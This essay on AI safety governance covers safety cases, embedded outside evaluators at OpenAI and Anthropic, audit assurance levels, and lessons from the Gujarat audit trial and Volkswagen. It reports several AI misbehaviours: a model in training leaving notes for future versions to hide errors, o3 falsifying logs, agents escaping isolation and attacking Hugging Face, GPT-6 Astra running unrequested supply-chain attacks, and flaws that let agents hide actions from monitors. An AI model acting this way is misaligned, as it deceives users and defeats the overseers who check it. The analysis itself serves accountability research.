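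The second change is more than a correction. Because dots is an agent that is always running, it has more chances to act without permission than a chatbot that waits for questions. An appendix may still be enough, since OpenAI describes dots as built on existing abilities. But as with Google's Deep Think, using a tested model doesn't establish that the old tests cover the new product.

### Safety cases

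In November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases, written arguments with evidence that a particular step is safe.

A safety case requires the company to explain why a release should go ahead before it can proceed, so a missing test leaves a gap in the company's argument. Under ordinary testing for dangerous abilities, the release goes ahead unless the results are alarming.

The author starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists several claims that could support the conclusion that a model won't cause severe harm on its own:

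- It can't carry out the harmful task autonomously.
- It reliably applies human values, even in unfamiliar situations.
- It understands and follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People or other AI systems will detect and stop harmful actions.
- The system's design denies it the access it would need.

OpenAI's July test of hacking agents shows how this could have helped. With most of the other safeguards off, a safety case for that test would have depended heavily on the last claim, that the agents couldn't reach the internet. The team would have had to support that claim by trying to break the isolation, and to write down what would prove it wrong. Staff had already seen forbidden internet access in late May, so to make the claim credibly in July, the team would first have had to show that OpenAI had repaired the isolation. OpenAI's legal framework already calls for a similar record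 of the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk "may no longer hold".

A safety case can also expose a mistaken belief that several safeguards fail separately. Suppose Larch has three, and each misses one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will miss the same action only once in 1,000 times. But if some shared weakness, such as a model that hides its reasoning, disables all three 2% of the time, the combined failure rate is about 2.1%:

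0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

That is 21 times as high, although each safeguard looks almost the same when Larch tests it alone. OpenAI says its layers of protection make it less dependent on any one of them. A good safety case would include evidence that the layers don't share a weakness.

The method still depends on who judges the argument. People who have spent weeks explaining why a launch is safe are badly placed to notice what they left out, and a polished document can make weak evidence look convincing. According to OpenAI's November account, the Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations and a board committee may oversee them. OpenAI also signed up four outside assessors that month, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company as saying that their work will begin by "complementing our safety cases". The assessors may find errors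 that OpenAI's staff missed, but complementing a safety case does not in itself give them the power to reject it.

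## Letting outside evaluators in

OpenAI's four assessors are part of a wider change in how AI companies use outsiders. Until recently, companies brought in outside reviewers only after training, shortly before a public launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. An embedded evaluator instead works inside the company, with access close to an employee's, while staff are still training the model and using it themselves.

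### What a test of the finished model misses

Developers use new models internally before customers get them, so a pre-launch test comes too late for anything that goes wrong during that internal use. METR made this argument in its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The break-in at Hugging Face was a clear later example. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that played the main role, so a pre-launch test of it might never have happened.

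A late test can also miss what a model picked up in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Someone who tests only the finished model might never learn of this habit, or of o3's habit of falsifying logs, which it did far less often by its release. Training records can also show that a good score means little. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a test for whether a model resists being shut down. A tester needs the training data to find out whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test.

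Finally, a company's most capable models may not be public. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. This was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

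The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, which the internal models make much harder to believe.

### What a few weeks inside can add

A trial at OpenAI gives some idea of what evaluators can find with inside access. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each of METR and Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents, with access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They also found a possible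 way for agents in Codex, the coding product, to get around security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions.

The first flaw was in OpenAI's internal monitoring, so a test of the model alone would not have found it. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

The terms were strict. OpenAI had someone accompany both researchers on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers couldn't independently disclose any such removals.

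### The agreements of late 2026

In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. The negotiations were difficult. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

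Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which evaluates AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitors; Transluce: gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests; Goodfire: models' internal activity during training |
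| Access | six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | six people, with selected models, code, training data and records | METR: intermediate models, transcripts and monitoring records from the chosen run; the others: whatever OpenAI thinks the work needs |
| Duration | no end date announced | four months | not announced |
| Payment | none, but METR receives free use of models | not disclosed | none for METR; not disclosed for the others |
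| Publication | METR's own assessments, with no veto for Anthropic | two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | findings, after OpenAI removes confidential material; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | confidential information |
| Staff conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to speak as they would to colleagues | approved staff only; Apollo needs confirmation before it publishes what they say | some discussions with researchers; full rules unclear |
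| Withheld | customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons; reportedly also internal Slack | reportedly internal Slack |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that none of the four assessors can read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. She adds that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

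METR can look into almost anything at Anthropic that an internal risk assessor could, while each outside evaluator at OpenAI has a particular job. Apollo, for example, will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These are good questions, and a narrow assignment lets Apollo gather the right experts and say clearly at the end whether the evidence supports each claim. But a team with a fixed list of questions is less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to include.

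METR has more freedom at OpenAI than the table might suggest, because it sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within the selected training run. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying METR will look for failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed.

### What Apollo can do with a tip from an employee

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently.

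Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing a training run. Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If Apollo finds the gap, it can report it without OpenAI's confirmation, although OpenAI may ask to redact confidential details. If Apollo can't access the records and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

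This rule is defensible because engineers can be wrong about what another team did, and a published rumour could harm someone who did nothing wrong. It also encourages Apollo to find documents, which are better evidence than one person's memory.

But the rule relies most on the company's word where records are missing. For example, a monitor that was never switched on may have left no log for Apollo to find. And when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns what somebody has been telling Apollo, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who.

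Employees can't easily start these conversations in private either. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved contacts an Apollo assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it has a process for providing statements about things assessors learn informally. These arrangements should work well for an engineer who wants to explain a confusing chart, but much less well for one who thinks their manager is hiding something.

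### The evaluators' own minimum conditions

On 18 September, before either company had announced its terms, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its five conditions cover independence, a range of evaluators, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access.

An independent evaluator must not be owned or governed by an AI company, do other significant business with the company it assesses, or accept payment that depends on its findings. METR accepts no payment at all. Apollo Research's published rules bar staff with a financial interest in a developer from taking part in that developer's evaluation. Goodfire's independence is less clear. It will use its commercial platform at OpenAI, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like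 contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is a good sign of independence, but a supplier that helps debug a model shouldn't also count as an independent evaluator of it.

OpenAI does better on the second condition, which calls for several organisations with different expertise. It signed four organisations at once, although all of them will work on alignment and safeguards. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit specialising in biological risks, and Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, but both have more limited access than METR.

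The transparency condition allows redactions only through a time-limited process and to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's categories fit this fairly well. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove "confidential information", which could cover almost anything inside a company, though it has agreed not to ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Both companies let evaluators discuss the redactions. The letter also calls for prompt, unfiltered contact between evaluators and the company's board, which neither company appears to have promised.

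Protection from retaliation includes safeguards against lawsuits and secure funding for evaluators who reach unwelcome conclusions. METR is in a strong position on funding because it doesn't depend on fees. It is less clear what would happen to the other organisations if an AI company stopped working with them.

The letter calls for outside evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders. Anthropic comes close to this standard, but it also withholds model architecture and legally privileged material. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo clearly falls short. It also falls short of Apollo's principle that an independent assessment needs employee-level access, including to records the developer might prefer to hide. Apollo acknowledges this and calls the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader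 rights.

### Familiar exceptions in the new agreements

Several exceptions in these agreements resemble those in the safety frameworks. Apollo may examine "selected" models during agreed periods, using "relevant" data. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or intellectual property. Each restriction is defensible, but OpenAI has most of the information needed to decide when it applies.

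The selection of models worries me most. METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which is a sensible place to start because a very capable model could do the most damage. But the model behind most of the July attack was only about the size of a commercial model, and few employees used it. An evaluator assigned to the largest run in June might never have looked at it. Apollo's work on internal use could cover such a model, but only if that model is selected.

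Anthropic makes different exceptions for different evaluators. It is developing three tiers of access. Only METR is in the highest, and Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic can therefore veto an outside review of one of the most serious risks it tests for. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review, and SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous report.

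### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

In September, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's November announcement described access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". According to Mowshowitz, the company linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord it signed in late September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge.

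OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims.

The published terms show that the first phase doesn't meet the pledge. Evaluators can speak only to approved staff and can't read the company's messages, restrictions that few employees face. Whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge is disputed, because OpenAI describes these agreements as a beginning and Altman's promise apparently had no deadline. Mowshowitz thinks the company appears to be backing away, but hopes the pilot will lead to something closer to what Altman described. He also credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to.

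#### The October dismissals

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them link their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The public record isn't enough to settle the matter.

One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, so talking to evaluators was part of his job. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's promise was "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak knows the subject unusually well, but he is in a dispute with OpenAI, which fired him.

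An investigator would need to know when OpenAI decided on the dismissals, what reason it recorded at the time, and which conversations with evaluators it had authorised. Even if OpenAI had good reasons unrelated to the evaluators, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators. The Forum's letter protects evaluators from retaliation but has no matching condition for the staff who talk to them. I think it should have one, because an evaluator's right to interview staff is of little use if the staff are afraid to answer.

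### A government test of GPT-6 Astra

Government testers are in a different position, because AI companies don't control their budgets. On 28 September, the UK's AISI published results from tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that, without being asked, Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the victim relies on, so that the victim installs harmful code. The environment was simulated, so the attacks harmed no one.

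AISI found Astra more than four times as likely as Sol to carry out this particular attack. But in the closest test in OpenAI's announcement of 1 September, Sol often fell for OpenAI's traps and Astra never did, so a reader would have concluded that Astra was much better than Sol at staying within its task.

Both results can be correct. OpenAI's traps tempted Astra to attack the security around a test, while AISI's simulation gave it a route through other people's software. OpenAI might have trained Astra to avoid the first kind of misbehaviour without affecting the second, or Astra might have recognised the traps. AISI's figure also doesn't apply directly to the public product, which refuses advanced hacking requests. Still, the results are a good argument for having more than one tester, because OpenAI's was reassuring about one kind of overreach and a differently designed test revealed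 another.

The timing was less helpful. AISI tested a pre-release version but published these figures 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out the model.

### What evaluators had published by December

Neither embedded programme appears to have published a report by early December 2026. Apollo hasn't said when its four months begin. If they began on the day OpenAI signed, they would end in mid-March 2027.

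METR's study of Anthropic's research comes closest to being an example. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. But the study used similar access, including interviews and results from unreleased models.

METR published the study on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate allows for more sources of error than the benchmark figure does. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Staff had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR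 treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't necessarily make the whole company faster by the same amount.

The study also bears on whether Anthropic has crossed one of its own thresholds. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. This was her own view, not a formal METR finding. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. An outsider could at least raise the question publicly before Anthropic had announced its answer.

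### Six people in a very large company

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He disputes Anthropic's comparison of its programme to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, because those examiners work in bigger teams and have decades of established practice to draw on. Six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and may spend most of their time keeping up with them.

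A rough calculation supports him. Six people working 40 hours a week for 17 weeks have 4,080 hours. In the Hugging Face incident alone, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them all at one minute each would take nearly 1,170 hours, more than a quarter of Apollo's total time.

Evaluators can read a random sample instead. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a serious problem that a reader would recognise, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one:

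1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the problem appears in only one transcript in 100,000, the chance of finding it falls to about 3%. A small team can therefore find common problems but will usually miss rare ones, unless it has good automated search tools. METR used AI agents to read much of the Hugging Face material, but those agents ran on one of the models under investigation.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluators draw the sample from all the transcripts. If the company picks the 3,000 transcripts, or leaves some models out, the evaluators can't generalize the result to the rest. Broad access is therefore especially valuable to a small team, even though the team can't read most of what it receives.

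Small teams have found real problems. Besides the trial at OpenAI, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring early in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. But finding a flaw takes much less work than showing that no serious flaws remain, and I think Krell is right to conclude that findings from six people should be treated as pilot results.

### Money and the risk of capture

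Companies also choose their evaluators, who may become reluctant to criticise a company that can decline to invite them back. Even an honest evaluator may start to give helpful staff the benefit of the doubt after working beside them for several months.

METR's work with Anthropic is the best example of an evaluator publicly criticising a developer without ending the relationship. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticised the small sample and the framing of a survey on the use of Anthropic's model, and said the company had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator.

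METR's funding also allows it to be critical. In August, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from the companies, although they give it access to their models and free use of them. METR uses the models for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so losing them would hurt its work. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no shares in the company and receive no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Free use of models isn't quite funding, but evaluators should disclose roughly how much of it they receive.

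One well-funded nonprofit can't assess every developer, though, and an evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it assesses will find it harder to be blunt. Companies could pay into a common fund for evaluators in proportion to their size, and someone else could assign the work, so that no company chooses and pays its own evaluator.

### Trade secrets

The companies' strongest objection is that an evaluator who works inside several of them could carry valuable secrets from one to another, even by accident. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident.

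Company-owned laptops and confidentiality agreements reduce this risk, but they don't settle what evaluators may publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful to its November conclusions. McCandlish acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about.

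I find the second reason fairly convincing, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help any company that wanted to go faster. Even with the redactions, METR was able to report the awkward conclusion that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, less than two months after the company's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down.

Readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, and METR says that the report isn't transparent about that evidence. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic or METR, could read the full version and publish a short statement on whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. Anthropic would have to trust a few more people with its secrets, but it could still keep them from competitors.

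## Auditing the developer, and what the law requires

Testing a model shows what it does under particular conditions. In an audit, independent people check a company's claims and conduct against a stated standard, using information the public can't see. Suppose Larch reports that its new model did badly on a hacking test. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. An auditor would also ask whether Larch tested every model its rules cover, whether customers got the version it tested, who approved the release and whether anyone objected.

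*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might approve a well-controlled public product while the company runs a riskier research model on internal servers. The company might loosen a filter or give its model a new tool the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might carry it out in small steps once software connects it to tools. And good protections on a public product don't prevent misuse of the model if a thief can copy its weights from a poorly guarded computer elsewhere in the company.

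For example, shortly before the break-in at Hugging Face, an auditor who had looked only at ChatGPT could have truthfully reported that OpenAI's safeguards were in place.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions. These organisations would probably get more work if audits became normal. This is a reason to treat the paper's optimistic dates for better audits with some caution, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

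### How much the auditor takes on trust

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much the auditor checked and how much they took on trust. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can find | Cost and readiness |
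|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents | most of what the company says | dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000–600,000; possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | several months; decision records, samples of training logs, staff interviews | that the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | careless safety work; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
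| AAL-3, high | several years; every model, the training data, and authority to examine anything | that the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous; unannounced inspections, checks on the computer hardware | that nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

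At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could also draw conclusions about the company's conduct, such as that its own test results were reproducible and that staff had followed the release rules.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every company whose models are within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They didn't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 was feasible at the time, and their dates assumed that large investments would begin soon. METR's access to Anthropic seems to me closest to AAL-2, although METR takes no payment from the company, which is one condition of AAL-3.

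The higher levels are difficult because the auditor has to establish that nothing important is missing. One approach is to check how the company used its computing power. If Larch's chips could have done 100 units of work in a month and its records account for only 90, the auditor can ask about the other ten. This is a promising way to find a secret training run, which needs a lot of chips. It wouldn't reveal that an executive waived a test, because skipping a test uses no computing power.

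Even a thorough audit goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and to lapse when those change materially. They also say the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. A refusal would then count against the company, whereas today a company can often set the limits of an outside review by contract.

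The price doesn't look like a serious obstacle for a large developer. An AAL-1 audit would cost roughly as much as ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra on a set of puzzle games. Finding enough people to do the work is a bigger problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI.

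### Rules on independence and payment

Under the proposal, a lead auditor may not directly own shares in the company under review, and everyone else on the team must disclose theirs. People who move between an AI company and an auditor must wait before working on that company's audits. An audit firm must keep its auditing separate from any consulting.

An auditor also should not depend on one client for much of its income. Other professions often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that this would be too strict for frontier AI. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an auditor that earns the same amount from each client needs at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and there are few companies at the frontier.

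The auditor's fee must never depend on the findings. Brundage and colleagues don't think this rule is enough, because an auditor with a fixed fee may still hope the company will hire it again. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other arrangements, such as payment by insurers, from a fund run by a regulator, or through an industry levy. They didn't choose among these options because there is little evidence about how well they work, and the best experiment on the subject concerns factories.

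### Who pays the auditor: a trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, some of the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to commission a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator's help. The trial covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat.

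Under the old system, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

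Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half the plants under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

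The remaining plants stayed under the old rules, and their audit reports were inaccurate. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit and that about 73% of all plants were in a narrow band just below it. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that band.

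Across all pollutants, the engineers found 55.7% of readings within the limit. The auditors' figure was 28.8 percentage points higher, so more than a quarter of their readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

The new rules reduced this false reporting by 81%, to about five percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones, so more honest firms joining the scheme can't explain the improvement.

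#### The effect on pollution

Average pollution at the plants under the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner waste water, but the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants.

The way the regulator punished plants probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under 50%. So a plant slightly over the limit risked little from an honest report. The average also depends partly on a few extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1%, the estimated fall shrank to about 0.11 standard deviations.

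I take two lessons from this. Honest audits can reduce harm, and they do so mainly where somebody punishes bad results.

#### How far it carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which is weaker evidence that the bonus helped. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

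AI companies and their assessors have the same basic conflict of interest, but their assessments are harder to check. An engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later and compare the readings, whereas no instrument exists for deciding whether a company's safeguards "sufficiently minimise" a catastrophic risk. Repeat checks would work better for narrower questions, such as whether a test result is reproducible or whether an approval came before the release.

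Random assignment would also be harder. The first year of the Gujarat trial involved 42 audit firms, many more than could competently examine a frontier developer today. An auditor needs months to learn how one of these developers works, so changing auditors every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex businesses such as those that financial auditors examine. For AI, a regulator could collect fees from every developer, assign each developer an auditor for perhaps three years, and pay another team to repeat a fifth of the work.

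The risk to its reputation may not be enough to stop an AI auditor from reporting too favorably on a client. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may matter more in a market with few auditors, but they think recent American financial history shows that it isn't enough without a regulator.

### Volkswagen and the official test

A company that knows what a test looks like can fool even an honest auditor. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had put software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars passed in the laboratory, but researchers at West Virginia University had measured the exhaust of two Volkswagen models on ordinary roads and found that one emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

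A model can develop evaluation awareness without anyone at the company intending it, so evaluation awareness isn't evidence of a fraud like Volkswagen's. The remedy is similar, though. Auditors should sometimes use the product through an ordinary customer's account, without telling the developer which account it is. Brundage and colleagues make the related point that if a company gives testers special treatment, the test no longer shows how its systems for catching abusive customers treat everyone else.

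### What a sample of decisions can show

Much of an audit consists of reading records, and there are usually too many to read. Suppose 5% of Larch's safety decisions broke one of its own rules, and an auditor picks 20 at random. The chance that all 20 followed the rules is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The auditor therefore has about a 64% chance of finding at least one breach, and would need 59 records to raise that chance to 95%. If the 20 records contain no breach, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 14%, calculated the same way as for failed hacking attempts.

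These figures assume that Larch makes many decisions. If it made only 40 in a year and two broke the rules, a sample of 20 would include at least one of those two about 76% of the time. Release decisions are rare enough that the auditor can read them all. Sampling is more useful for the many small choices about test set-ups, borderline answers and discarded runs.

The auditor must also draw the sample from a complete list. If an executive waives a test by phone and nobody records the decision, no sample of written decisions will include it. The auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the records with launch dates, staff interviews and computer logs.

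### Audits against weak rules

Even if the auditor read every record and found that Larch always followed its rules, the auditor would learn little about safety if the rules let Larch do almost anything. A higher assurance level wouldn't help, because the levels measure how sure the auditor is and don't depend on how demanding the rules are. For example, an AAL-4 audit of xAI's June 2026 framework could not find a breach of a numerical limit, because the framework doesn't contain one.

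Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's conduct with the law and industry best practice, as well as with its own policies. But they note that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require a company to have some kind of policy. No generally accepted audit criteria are detailed enough for frontier AI, either.

I think the objection is right about safety, but it goes too far if it means that such audits are worthless. An audit against a company's own rules can show whether the company follows them. An auditor with access to Google's records could have settled most of the factual dispute over Deep Think, even though Google wrote the rule. But these audits risk rewarding companies for promising less, because a company with vague rules will pass more easily than one with strict rules.

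### Who should write the standards

AI companies know the technology best and can revise a standard within weeks. They also have a reason to write one they already meet. Auditors could write the standards instead, but if companies can choose their auditor, the auditor with the most lenient standard may get the most business.

A government body would have more authority and less of a conflict of interest. California considered creating one while debating SB 813, which became its law on AI auditors. The January version would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The bill's source was Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification of AI. Someone from Fathom also contributed to the Brundage paper. The commission was still in the bill at the end of June, when the bill's subject had become "artificial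 intelligence safety standards", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators removed the commission before the final vote.

Critics of a state commission usually argue that governments move slowly and struggle to match the salaries of AI companies. Another objection is that rules may conflict. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed even the reduced bill, saying that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

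Brundage and colleagues favour a mixture of public and private control, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The United States created this nonprofit to supervise financial auditors after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. An AI equivalent would write standards, subject to the government's final approval, inspect auditors' work and withdraw their credentials. It could pay its staff more than a government department could. To limit industry influence, its board would include many people from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments could appoint members.

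They also describe proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk and leave private organisations to find efficient ways of staying below it. An advantage is that elected officials would decide how much risk the public should accept. But someone would have to measure the risk, and no existing test could show, for example, whether a model had less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a mass-casualty attack.

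The PCAOB model seems the best of these to me, but it needs legislation and would take years to set up. In the meantime, governments could impose minimum rules that don't depend on measuring catastrophic risk. For example, they could require a developer to test every model above a certain size, keep the full results, record every waiver and report how many attempts it made, all of which auditors could check now.

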